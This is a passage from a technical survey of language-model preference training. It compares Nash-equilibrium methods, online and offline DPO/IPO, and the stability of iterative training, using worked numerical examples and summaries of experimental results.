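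max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching. The game is the same for both players, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the weekend example, each single recommendation must tie with the equilibrium policy. The beach's win rate is 15 points above an even split against the city and 10 points below it against the mountains. The beach therefore ties when 15 times the policy's probability of recommending the city equals 10 times its probability of recommending the mountains. Combining this with the same calculation for the other two answers gives a unique solution of 50 per cent beach, 20 per cent city and 30 per cent mountains.

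Munos and colleagues also charge each player the usual KL penalty. The equilibrium is then unique and satisfies

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z

This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with an answer's win rate against the policy itself in place of a fixed reward. IPO uses the win rate against a fixed policy, so the formula gives its optimum directly. Here, π* appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm has to approach it in steps. The table compares the results when the reference model gives all three answers equally often.

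| | Beach | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| RLHF with the Bradley–Terry reward, β = 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| The same, β = 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Equilibrium, no penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Rewards and win rates use different scales, so the same β does not mean the same strength of penalty in the two methods. The difference between the methods is clearer without a penalty, because RLHF settles on one answer while the equilibrium mixes all three. The equilibrium also changes smoothly with the population. In an example from Munos and colleagues, with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, a tiny change in the proportions switches the RLHF policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium keeps all three probabilities close to a third.

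Part of the argument applies even without cycles. In the earlier example where 60 per cent of people preferred answer X to each alternative, the reward model ranked Y first, but the equilibrium without a penalty always gives X. An ideal preference model's predictions also do not depend on which other answers the developers collected, unlike a reward model's scores. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers can keep a preference model from one round to the next and add new comparisons to it. With limited data, the preference model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

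Average reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give three answers rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69 and require the policy to give the first answer twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But the third answer beats that mixture 50.5 per cent of the time. A KL penalty can restrict the policy in a similar way, although the two options in this example are nearly equal on both measures.

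### The last policy and the average policy

The simplest way to train is to replace the policy in each round with the best reply to it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which applies equilibrium training to image generators, warns that this can be unstable because each new policy may be very different from the last. In the weekend example, the best reply to a policy that always recommends the beach is the mountains, the best reply to the mountains is the city, and the best reply to the city is the beach.

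Mirror descent takes smaller steps. With s for the step size, each round sets

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(s · P(y ≻ πₜ))

so answers that beat the current policy become more likely. For updates of this kind, the standard theorems show average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium while the current policy may keep circling it. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

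Suppose three successive policies recommend only the beach, only the mountains and only the city. If the developer picks one of them for each user, with equal probability, the best opponent beats this mixture only 53 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps only the last policy, which always recommends the city, a policy that always recommends the beach beats it 65 per cent of the time. Using the mixture would require storing every policy from training, which is impractical with large language models.

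### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, a version of mirror descent, to converge in the last iterate. The policy's opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model:

opponent(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − sβ) · π₀(y)^(sβ)

If the current policy splits three answers 90/5/5, the reference model gives them equally often and sβ is 0.125, the opponent is a blend of the two that splits them 86/7/7. The next policy starts from this blend and raises the probability of the answers that beat it. Pulling the opponent towards the fixed reference model at every step keeps the policy from circling.

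For the penalised game, Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the equilibrium's KL divergence from the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 nats after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes that win rates are known exactly and that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas a language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from the same weights.

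The version for language models uses a policy gradient. The policy generates one answer, the blend generates another, and the preference model estimates the probability that the first is better. The reward is that probability minus one half, minus the KL penalty. The one half acts as a baseline, so this version needs no value network.

### Equilibrium training with a loss like DPO's

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids policy gradients. In each round, its ideal algorithm calculates every answer's win rate against the current policy and trains the next policy so that its implicit rewards match those rates. This version converges only on average.

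In the practical version, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compares them with one another and with its own answer. The program keeps pairs of answers with clearly different win rates and trains the policy on them with a DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference model. At the end, the developer keeps the saved policy that does best on validation data. This procedure is very close to iterative DPO with GPT-4 as the judge.

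Rosset and colleagues prove that an exact round never produces a policy that loses to its predecessor more than half the time. In a cycle, however, a policy can beat its predecessor in every round and get no closer to the equilibrium, because the mountains beat the beach, the city beats the mountains and the beach beats the city.

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) also train in rounds against the current policy, but with a much smaller judge, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters. Their method, SPPO, needs only prompts and no stronger language model to write or label answers. Its convergence guarantee, too, covers only the average policy.

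### Looking ahead, or adding an anchor

Two methods from 2025 aim for stronger last-iterate guarantees. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) makes each update in two steps. The policy first takes a trial step using win rates against itself. The program then calculates win rates against the trial policy and uses them to take the real step from the original starting point. If a policy recommends the beach too often, for example, the trial step moves it towards the mountains. Against the trial policy, the mountains win less often and the city wins more often, so the real step overshoots less.

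Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact win rates, EGPO's distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant fraction per step. Random errors in the win rates add a fixed amount to the final distance without slowing the approach. The theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. At β = 0.1, the bound on the distance halves about every 50 steps with three answers and about every 14 million steps with a million answers. A language model has far more possible answers, so the theorem gives little indication of how quickly EGPO converges in practice.

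*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain self-play with a policy gradient has the same updates as IPO on fresh samples, apart from scaling and clipping. The paper's convergence guarantee for self-play requires a large enough β, and self-play may not converge otherwise. Its proximal-point method adds a penalty for moving away from a recent policy, which makes each stage of the game easier to solve. The new policy replaces that recent policy in the penalty before the next stage.

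The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated average of the policy's weights as the moving anchor. If λ is the sum of the two penalty weights and p is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, the loss on a pair is

(h − (p − ½)/λ)²

Here h is the log-ratio gap from IPO, measured against a blend of the reference model and the moving anchor. When the judge is certain, this loss is the IPO loss with λ in place of β.

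### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to compare the results. The table shows how the opponent's blend affected the win rate against a model trained with standard RLHF.

| Reference model's weight in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
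| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference model only) | 14.8% |

Training only against the reference model worked badly, which supports updating the opponent as the policy improves. The results at low weights vary without a clear pattern, so the 59.8 per cent may be partly due to chance. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish an advantage over RLHF, because the two methods used different judges and nobody tuned the settings carefully.

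Rosset and colleagues report the largest gain, from 7 to 33 per cent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 with a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and some of the answers during training, and a version of GPT-4 also judges that test. SPPO reached 28.5 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 38.8 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These scores show that the methods can train good chat models, but differences in starting models, judges and data prevent a fair ranking.

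Zhou and colleagues compared several equilibrium methods using a 2-billion-parameter policy and a fixed judge of the same size. EGPO beat the starting model 77 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for both Nash-MD and IPO on fresh samples. Head to head, it beat IPO 56 to 58 per cent of the time and Nash-MD 53 to 56 per cent. They used the same judge to provide the training signal, choose the saved versions and measure the final win rates, so the results show that EGPO optimised the judge's preferences better, but not that people would prefer its answers.

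Tiapkin and colleagues tested 4-billion-parameter models using a separate 27-billion-parameter judge. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4 per cent of the time and online IPO 56.3 per cent of the time, with 99.9 per cent confidence intervals of about ±1.7 points. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8 per cent of the time, although only online IPO of the two is designed to reach the equilibrium. Having the right target in theory was therefore not enough to produce a better model.

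### How far an equilibrium represents disagreement

Equilibrium methods are iterative because an answer's value depends on the answers the policy currently produces, which change as it learns. SPIN also trains a policy against its predecessor, but the human-written answer always counts as the preferred one, so there is no preference game to solve. Equilibrium methods are distributional because they keep the vote share for every pair of answers and can spread the policy's probability over several answers.

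Equilibrium methods are not designed to reproduce the population's split of opinion. In the weekend example, the city is the first choice of 35 per cent of people, but the equilibrium without a penalty recommends it only 20 per cent of the time. If there are only two answers and people split 60/40, that equilibrium gives the majority answer every time. With the penalty at β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the figure falls to 73 per cent. Like other methods that use only comparisons, equilibrium methods also cannot detect when an answer badly harms a minority.

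### How often preferences run in circles

The case for these methods would be stronger if cycles were known to be common in people's comparisons of language-model answers. If people ranked three answers at random, a large population would produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. Shared tastes can make cycles rarer, and adding answers creates more opportunities for one. When the method has no penalty term, a cycle affects the equilibrium only if no answer beats all the others.

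The usual test sets can show whether a preference model is able to learn a cycle, but not how often people's preferences form one, because researchers build the cycles into the data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes ratings of answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changes which quality decides each comparison until the preferences form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same approach.

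*Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by several measures, including accuracy, speed and length, and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects on a knowledge test. It searched many combinations of models and measures for at least one cycle, and it used no human preferences. The result shows that conflicting criteria easily produce cycles, so cycles are plausible when annotators care about different qualities.

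A language model used as a judge can also produce cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings, like those of the three groups in the weekend example. An equilibrium based on such a judge might balance the judge's inconsistencies instead of disagreements between people.

Zhou and colleagues call their judge non-transitive because magnetic preference optimisation, another equilibrium method, beat Nash-MD head to head despite a slightly lower win rate against the starting model. This result conflicts with Bradley–Terry but is not a cycle, since the three models can still be ranked consistently.

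### Fresh samples and the cost of comparing pairs

Critics can argue that equilibrium methods do well because they train on fresh answers. This objection is strongest against Direct Nash Optimization, whose practical version differs little from iterative DPO. Fresh answers don't explain all of Nash Prox's advantage, because online DPO and online IPO also used them. But Nash Prox scored only 3.4 points above an even split against online DPO, and that lead may come from its moving anchor, which makes updates steadier whether or not the judge's preferences contain cycles. Fresh sampling may also not be enough. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that equilibrium methods need to search deliberately for informative answers, as some versions of iterative DPO do.

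A pairwise judge takes more computation to run than a reward model, which is one reason Dong and colleagues trained with a reward model. Estimating an answer's win rate against the current policy also requires several answers from that policy for comparison. SPPO shows that the judge can be small, but a poor judge can destabilise training. According to *S-SPPO* (2026), a policy can degenerate when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean nearly the same thing. A model trained with the paper's remedy, which includes correcting those labels, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

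The algorithms with stronger guarantees require extra computation. EGPO calculates two steps for every update, and Nash-MD samples from a blend of two models. Tiapkin and colleagues left both out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that the available implementations would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

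## Why training on fresh answers helps

Equilibrium methods, iterative DPO and standard RLHF all train on answers the policy has just written, which usually works better than training on a fixed set of answers. This is unsurprising when people label the new answers, because each label adds information. It is harder to explain why fresh answers also help when they are labelled by a judge fitted to the original comparisons, since training on fresh answers and training on the fixed set then rely on the same human choices.

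Swamy and colleagues state the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A judge therefore contains no more information than the comparisons used to fit it. Sampling from the policy adds none either, since the samples depend only on the policy's weights and on chance.

The theorem limits how much an ideal learner could learn from the comparisons. A real network trained for a few thousand steps may learn much less, and how much it learns may depend on the form of the data. Researchers disagree about where offline training falls short.

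### A controlled comparison from 2024

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training in an experiment that researchers still debate. They used a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters. It relabelled pairs of answers from four datasets: Reddit summaries, helpfulness dialogues, harmlessness dialogues and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They trained the offline policies directly on those labels. For the online policies, they fitted a smaller proxy preference model to the same labels and used it to compare fresh pairs of answers throughout training.

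The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters and came from the older T5X family of models. Online and offline training both used the IPO loss, so PPO's value network and clipped update could not account for any difference. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL distance from the starting model. They did not try to equalise computing power, which online training needs more of. They measured quality by win rate against a strong fixed policy, with the gold model as the judge.

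Online and offline training both led to over-optimisation on all four datasets. The online policies generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak, with the widest gap on summaries and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for those runs and only one configuration for the online runs.

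### Explanations that failed

Online training might do better than offline training because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated, along with the proxy's labels. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the policy starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs heavily, training on them was little better than training on the original offline dataset, even though the answers and labels had not changed. Light shuffling did no harm. With heavy shuffling, a policy at the start of training learns from answers that only a much later policy would be likely to write.

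This result has exceptions. On the Chatbot Arena data, the shuffled pairs brought offline training much closer to online training. They also matched online training when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the better answer in each pair. With larger policies, the shuffled pairs closed more of the gap on two of the three tasks tested. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the coverage explanation for small policies trained with IPO, but weaker evidence in other settings.

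Another possibility was that the fixed answers were not good enough. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from a policy that had finished online training, which wrote much better answers, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. In theory, the IPO optimum maximises the win rate against whichever policy wrote the data, so better data should have helped. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes every possible answer can appear in the data. A highly trained policy writes only a narrow range of answers. If the starting model would hardly ever write either answer in a pair, changing their relative probability may have little effect on the answers it does write.

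The offline policies ranked answers more accurately than the online ones but wrote worse answers. When Tang and colleagues used the policies as implicit preference models, the offline ones ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the original pairs correctly, while the online ones stayed slightly below 50 per cent. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy correlated only weakly with the win rate. The probability of the preferred answers also fell most sharply in the offline runs. IPO allows this fall for the same reason as DPO.

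Larger policies did not remove the gap either, although it narrowed slowly as they grew to 3 and then 11 billion parameters. Switching to the imitation loss left a gap on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, so the gap did not come mainly from the way the IPO loss contrasts preferred and rejected answers.

### Data close to the starting policy

One change to the offline data consistently made a difference. Tang and colleagues paired answers from different stages of an online run. Pairing answers from step 800 with answers from step 4,000 helped little. Pairing the starting model's answers with those from step 800 worked much better. Both sets contrasted a weaker policy with a stronger one, but only the second included answers that the starting model was likely to write.

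This supports using data close to the starting policy, but doing so does not eliminate the gap. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on both answers in every pair of the original dataset, so those answers were already close to the model's own, and the new pairs were not clearly better. Training also moves the policy away from its starting point, so keeping the data close requires generating new answers, as iterative methods do.

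### Whether the judge accounts for the gain

Zhang and colleagues argue that Tang and colleagues overlooked the quality of the preference model. Online and iterative methods use an explicit preference model, whereas offline DPO relies on the implicit one inside the policy. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data. Both kinds started from the same fine-tuned network and were trained on the same comparisons.

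The explicit model predicted the gold model's preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled answers. The DICE experiments had slightly favoured the implicit model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also found that implicit models tend to generalise worse, even with the same data, loss and underlying network. This was especially clear when answers were worded differently from those in the training data.

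Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model computes its score. In the 1.4-billion-parameter network, the explicit model computes a single number from the network's final internal state, using about 2,000 weights. The implicit model adds up a log-probability ratio for every token, using an output layer with about 103 million weights. More flexible models fit noise in the data more easily. When they assigned the training labels at random, the implicit model memorised them almost perfectly, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. The test used only three passes through the data, so it may measure how quickly each model memorises labels at those settings rather than what each could eventually represent.

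Researchers still disagree about the cause. Swamy and colleagues think explicit reward models do better because judging an answer is simpler than writing one. Razin and colleagues challenge the idea that, on tasks where judging is simpler, an implicit reward model struggles because it has to both judge and write answers.

### DP3O: the judge without the fresh answers

If much of the gain comes from the judge, offline training should be able to capture it. Zhang and colleagues designed distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O) to do this. They first fit an explicit preference model to the original comparisons. The model then goes back over the same pairs and gives each a probability p that the preferred answer really is better. A setting α between 0 and 1 blends this probability with the original label to give a target t:

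t = α + (1 − α) · p

DP3O loss = −t · log σ(β · h) − (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(β · h))

Here h is the policy's log-ratio gap, as in DPO. At α = 1, the target is always 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. At lower values of α, the loss is smallest at a finite gap that differs from pair to pair, unlike in IPO. With α = 0 and β = 0.1, this gap is 4.1 for a pair with p = 0.6 and 29 for a pair with p = 0.95.

The table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the dataset.

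| Source of the preference signal | Fixed answers | Fresh answers, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels for fixed answers, implicit judge for fresh ones | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Explicit judge, choosing a winner | – | 72.7% |
| Explicit judge, giving probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0% | 74.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O trained on fixed answers as comparable to iterative DPO, with about 42 per cent less training time (1.55 hours against 2.67). That description is fair for the win rate against the starting model, which was 82.7 per cent for DP3O and 84.3 per cent for iterative DPO. Against the dataset's preferred answers, however, DP3O won only 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for iterative DPO. DP3O's average across the two measures was halfway between those of offline and iterative DPO.

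The probabilities themselves seem to matter. Softening alone does not explain the benefit, since two versions of DPO that soften every label by the same amount did worse than plain DPO. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the original labels, DP3O beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for iterative DPO. Unlike a hard label, a probability near one half causes only a small change to the policy.

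These results support a large role for the judge, but fresh answers still added 3.5 points with the implicit judge and 6.3 points with DP3O. Part of that gain may come from how the pairs were selected, because each fresh pair contained the best and worst of eight answers. The paper reports no error bars for these figures, and the results come from one dataset with gold labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

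### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how fresh answers can help even when the judge is perfect. It analyses a simplified policy that scores answers by the same kind of weighted features as the theory of exploration. As in that theory, comparisons provide little information about a feature that hardly varies among the sampled answers.

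Their coverage number C measures this problem. It is the smallest number such that no combination of features varies more than C times as much among the ideal policy's answers as among the sampled ones. A large C therefore means poor coverage. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance r between the sampling policy's weights and the ideal policy's. After a round of DPO on n new comparisons, the new distance satisfies, leaving out constants and logarithms,

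(new distance)² ≈ C(r)/n

Each round reduces the distance and so improves coverage, which makes the next round's comparisons more informative. Suppose that C(r) = exp(2r), the starting distance is 3, and each round uses about 400 comparisons. The distance falls to 1 after one round, 0.14 after two and 0.06 after three. An offline learner that takes all 1,200 comparisons from the starting policy only reaches about 0.6. To match the third round, it would need roughly 300 times as many comparisons as the first batch contains.

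Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to come within a distance ε of the ideal policy, where C is the coverage number for the starting policy. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting policy. Both methods still need about C comparisons before they make progress, because a policy that almost never writes a good answer rarely gives the judge one to choose. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimisation as mainly reshaping what a policy already produces.

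The theorem only partly solves the original puzzle, because it assumes that every fresh pair receives a label drawn from people's true preferences, so that each round brings new information. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if a fixed judge supplies the labels, the policy approaches the judge's preferences instead, including its errors.

In an experiment on Reddit summaries, a reward model labelled answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. One version trained for five rounds on fresh answers, and the other made five passes over the first round's answers. Over five runs, the version with fresh answers clearly did better, while the other levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. The reward model cannot explain this difference, since both versions used the same one. The number of labels might explain it, because the fresh version trained on five times as many distinct pairs.

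### Where the accounts conflict

Tang and colleagues reject data coverage as the explanation for why fresh answers help, whereas Kim and colleagues make it central. Part of their disagreement is over what "coverage" means. Tang and colleagues asked whether a fixed collection contains a wide enough range of answers, while Kim and colleagues ask how informative each new batch is about the ideal policy, given how much the current policy has improved.

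The coverage theory still does not easily explain the shuffling experiment. It assumes that each round finds the policy that best fits its data, and the best fit to a set of pairs does not depend on their order. The shuffled data included the informative late pairs, so training on it should have worked well if this assumption held. The poor result suggests an optimisation problem, in which small steps through unfamiliar answers do not bring a real network to the best fit. Larger policies made better use of the shuffled data, which is consistent with this explanation.

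The same experiment shows that the judge cannot fully explain the benefit of fresh answers. An explicit preference model labelled the shuffled pairs, which should have given offline training the advantage that Zhang and colleagues describe, but this was not enough for most of the datasets. DP3O, by contrast, applies the judge to the original answers, and Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred half of them. The two findings are compatible if a better judge helps mainly on answers that the policy is reasonably likely to write.

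Fresh answers can also help without any judge. Song and colleagues saw a benefit from adding a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples, which suggests that part of the gain comes from keeping control over answers missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues found evidence that better regularisation of this kind is not the whole explanation, so the judge and the sampling may both contribute too.

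### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies varies the answers and the judge independently while holding the number of pairs constant. A decisive experiment would use four sets of answers: the original pairs, new pairs sampled entirely from the starting model, pairs sampled in rounds from the changing policy, and those same pairs in shuffled order. An implicit judge, an explicit judge and the gold model would each label every set. All twelve training runs would use the same loss, number of pairs, number of training steps and rule for choosing pairs. The researchers would then compare the resulting policies at equal KL distances.

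If the benefit comes from the explicit judge, replacing the implicit judge with it should raise the win rate on every set, and sampling in rounds should do little better than sampling everything from the starting model. If the order of the data matters, as Tang and colleagues found, training on the rounds in order should beat training on a shuffled copy, whichever judge supplies the labels. If the coverage theory is right, rounds should beat samples from the starting model when the gold model labels both, and shuffling should do little harm if training continues until the policy fits the data.

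Such an experiment would be practical at small scale. Zhang and colleagues needed 2.67 hours for iterative DPO on four graphics cards. At that rate, running each of the twelve versions five times would take about 160 hours.

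## Whether repeated training settles, oscillates or collapses

Training on fresh answers creates a feedback loop, because the policy generates the answers and comparisons of those answers then change the policy. In many recipes, the new policy also becomes the next reference model. Most published runs end after two to five rounds, too early to show whether training settles, oscillates or collapses. A theory from 2026 describes the long-run behaviour in a simplified setting. Experiments on trained language models support parts of it but also show failures it doesn't cover.

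### A model of the loop

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds of IPO for one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Three settings describe a training recipe:

- α is how far the reference model follows the policy. At 0 the original reference model stays in place, and at 1 the latest policy replaces it every round.
- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source, such as an older model.
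- η is the strength of each update, equal to 1/β.

Write w(y) for the probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from this mixture of sources. If the win rates are known exactly, each round produces

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−α) · πₜ(y)^α · exp(η · w(y))

If the policy stops changing, πₜ₊₁ equals πₜ, and solving for the policy gives π₀ · exp(η · w/(1 − α)), rescaled to sum to one. In the long run, a partly refreshed reference model therefore acts like a fixed one with a penalty weight of (1 − α)β. At α = 0.9, this weight is a tenth of the β the developer set.

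Many iterative methods use α = 1. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares this choice to the proximal point method, which Nash Prox also uses. Each step stays close to the previous policy, but nothing keeps later policies close to the starting one.

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose there are three answers, and each beats the next with probability ½ + a, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the reference model and the fixed source give all three equally often. Training leaves a policy that also gives them equally often unchanged, because every answer then wins half the time. Whether training settles at this policy depends on whether small deviations from it shrink.

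Let the policy's probabilities be ⅓ + u₁, ⅓ + u₂ and ⅓ + u₃, where the deviations add up to zero. The first answer beats the second and loses to the third, so its win rate is ½ + aλ(u₂ − u₃). Near an even split, a small change in an answer's log-probability changes its probability by a third as much. The next round's deviation is therefore

u₁′ = α · u₁ + (aηλ/3) · (u₂ − u₃)

with matching formulas for the other two answers. The α term shrinks the existing deviation. The other term pushes the policy towards whichever answer beats the one it currently favours. Treated as vectors, the two terms are at right angles, and the second is √3 · aηλ/3 times as long as the old deviation. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

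new squared distance = (α² + a²η²λ²/3) · old squared distance

If the number in brackets is above 1, the deviation grows, and Chen and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating. The table shows three cases with α = 0.9 and a = 0.3, so each majority is 80 to 20.

| ηλ | α² + a²η²λ²/3 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 | Oscillates |
| 1 | 0.84 | Recovers from small deviations |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | Converges from any starting policy |

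At ηλ = 4, a small deviation grows by about 14 per cent per round and takes about ten rounds to complete a cycle. A policy that starts 1 percentage point off balance is only about 2 points off after five rounds, so a typical project would stop before anyone noticed the growing oscillation.

With α = 1, the total exceeds 1 whenever any samples are on-policy, and smaller updates only slow the growth. A fixed reference model (α = 0) does not guarantee stability either. For example, with fully on-policy sampling and β = 0.1, ηλ is 10 and the total is 3.

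The guarantee in the last row comes from a stricter condition, which applies to any set of preferences:

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖A‖ < 1

Here A is the table of win rates minus one half, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. When the condition holds, any two policies move closer together every round, so training reaches the same result from any starting point. For the three-way cycle, ‖A‖ is √3 · a, or 0.52. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.98 at ηλ = 0.3 and 1.16 at ηλ = 1, so in the middle row the theory rules out growth of small deviations but doesn't cover large ones.

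The condition becomes very demanding with many answers. When the preferences are unknown, (K − 1)/2 can replace ‖A‖, where K is the number of answers. With 1,000 answers and a fixed reference model, ηλ would then have to be below 0.004. Training may still be stable if ηλ is higher.

### When preferences have a clear order

Repeated training can also collapse the policy onto a single answer. Chen and colleagues study strongly ordered preferences, where the answers have a ranking and each answer beats those far below it at least as often as it beats those just below it. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. If no two neighbouring answers are equally good and α = 1, the policy's entropy eventually falls every round, and the policy ends up always giving the top answer.

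An example with two answers, one preferred to the other 60% of the time, shows how this happens. The better answer's win rate is 0.1 higher than the other's, whichever answers the developers sample. At β = 0.1, each round therefore adds 1 to the better answer's log-odds, on top of the reference model's contribution. The table assumes that the original reference model favours neither answer.

| α | After three rounds | In the long run |
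|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73/27 | 73/27 |
| 0.5 | 85/15 | 88/12 |
| 0.9 | 94/6 | 99.995/0.005 |
| 1 | 95/5 | 100/0 |

After three rounds, the policies at α = 0.9 and α = 1 look nearly the same, although only one still has an anchor. Both almost never give the answer that 40 per cent of people prefer, so entropy collapse has led to preference collapse.

For α below 1, Chen and colleagues prove that when ηλ/(1 − α) is large enough, the top answer's share eventually reaches at least

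1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1)

where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest gap between neighbouring answers' win rates against the fixed source. The bound can be very loose. In the two-answer example with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, it guarantees a share of only 60 per cent, when the true share is 99.995 per cent. It also guarantees nothing as λ approaches 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover fully on-policy training.

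Chen and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration, because its influence fades over the rounds. This claim is too strong when α is below 1. In the example, the reference model's log-odds carry over in full to the final policy. If the reference model favours the less popular answer 90/10, the final policy still favours the more popular one 99.96/0.04, so a moderate difference hardly matters. But the log-odds between two long answers can be much larger than 10, and then the reference model could determine the outcome.

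On-policy sampling can speed up the concentration when there are more than two answers. Suppose two good answers have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1 and 0 and a bad one has a reward of −5. The good answers beat the bad one 99.8 and 99.3 per cent of the time, so comparisons with it barely separate them. Their win rates against the weaker good answer are 73 and 50 per cent. At β = 0.1, sampling only the bad answer for comparison multiplies the odds of the better good answer over the weaker one by 1.04, while sampling only the weaker good answer multiplies them by 10. As the policy improves, it samples more good answers, so training favours the best of them more strongly.

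Sampling good answers can also help training favour an answer that beats every rival. Such an answer can still have a lower average win rate than another, as in the earlier example of X, Y and Z. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution gives such an answer the highest probability for every set of preferences, but that for each set that has such an answer, some distribution does. In the example, X comes out ahead of Y if the developers rarely sample Z.

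They reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO, which can also oscillate or collapse when its own output feeds back into training.

### Simulations on preference tables

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers they chose one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. The resulting tables each covered four answers, and 118 had cycles while 4,924 were strongly ordered. They then ran the update formula on each table for 3,000 rounds.

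On the tables with cycles, raising α or ηλ increased the average size of the oscillations, though the effect varied widely between tables. On the ordered tables, raising either setting drove the final entropy towards zero. The oscillation and collapse predicted by the theory therefore also occur outside the symmetrical three-answer cycle.

These simulations used small matrices rather than language models. A language model's answers all depend on the same weights, and developers must estimate its win rates from a few samples. Choosing the quality at random also helped create the cycles, so the 118 tables don't show how common cycles are.

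### Accuracy rises while variety falls

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for ways in which language models that seemed to be improving were getting worse. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they had each model write 50 answers to every training problem and used known solutions to identify the correct ones. One version of the training then applied DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect answers, another fine-tuned the model on the correct answers alone, and a third alternated between these two methods.

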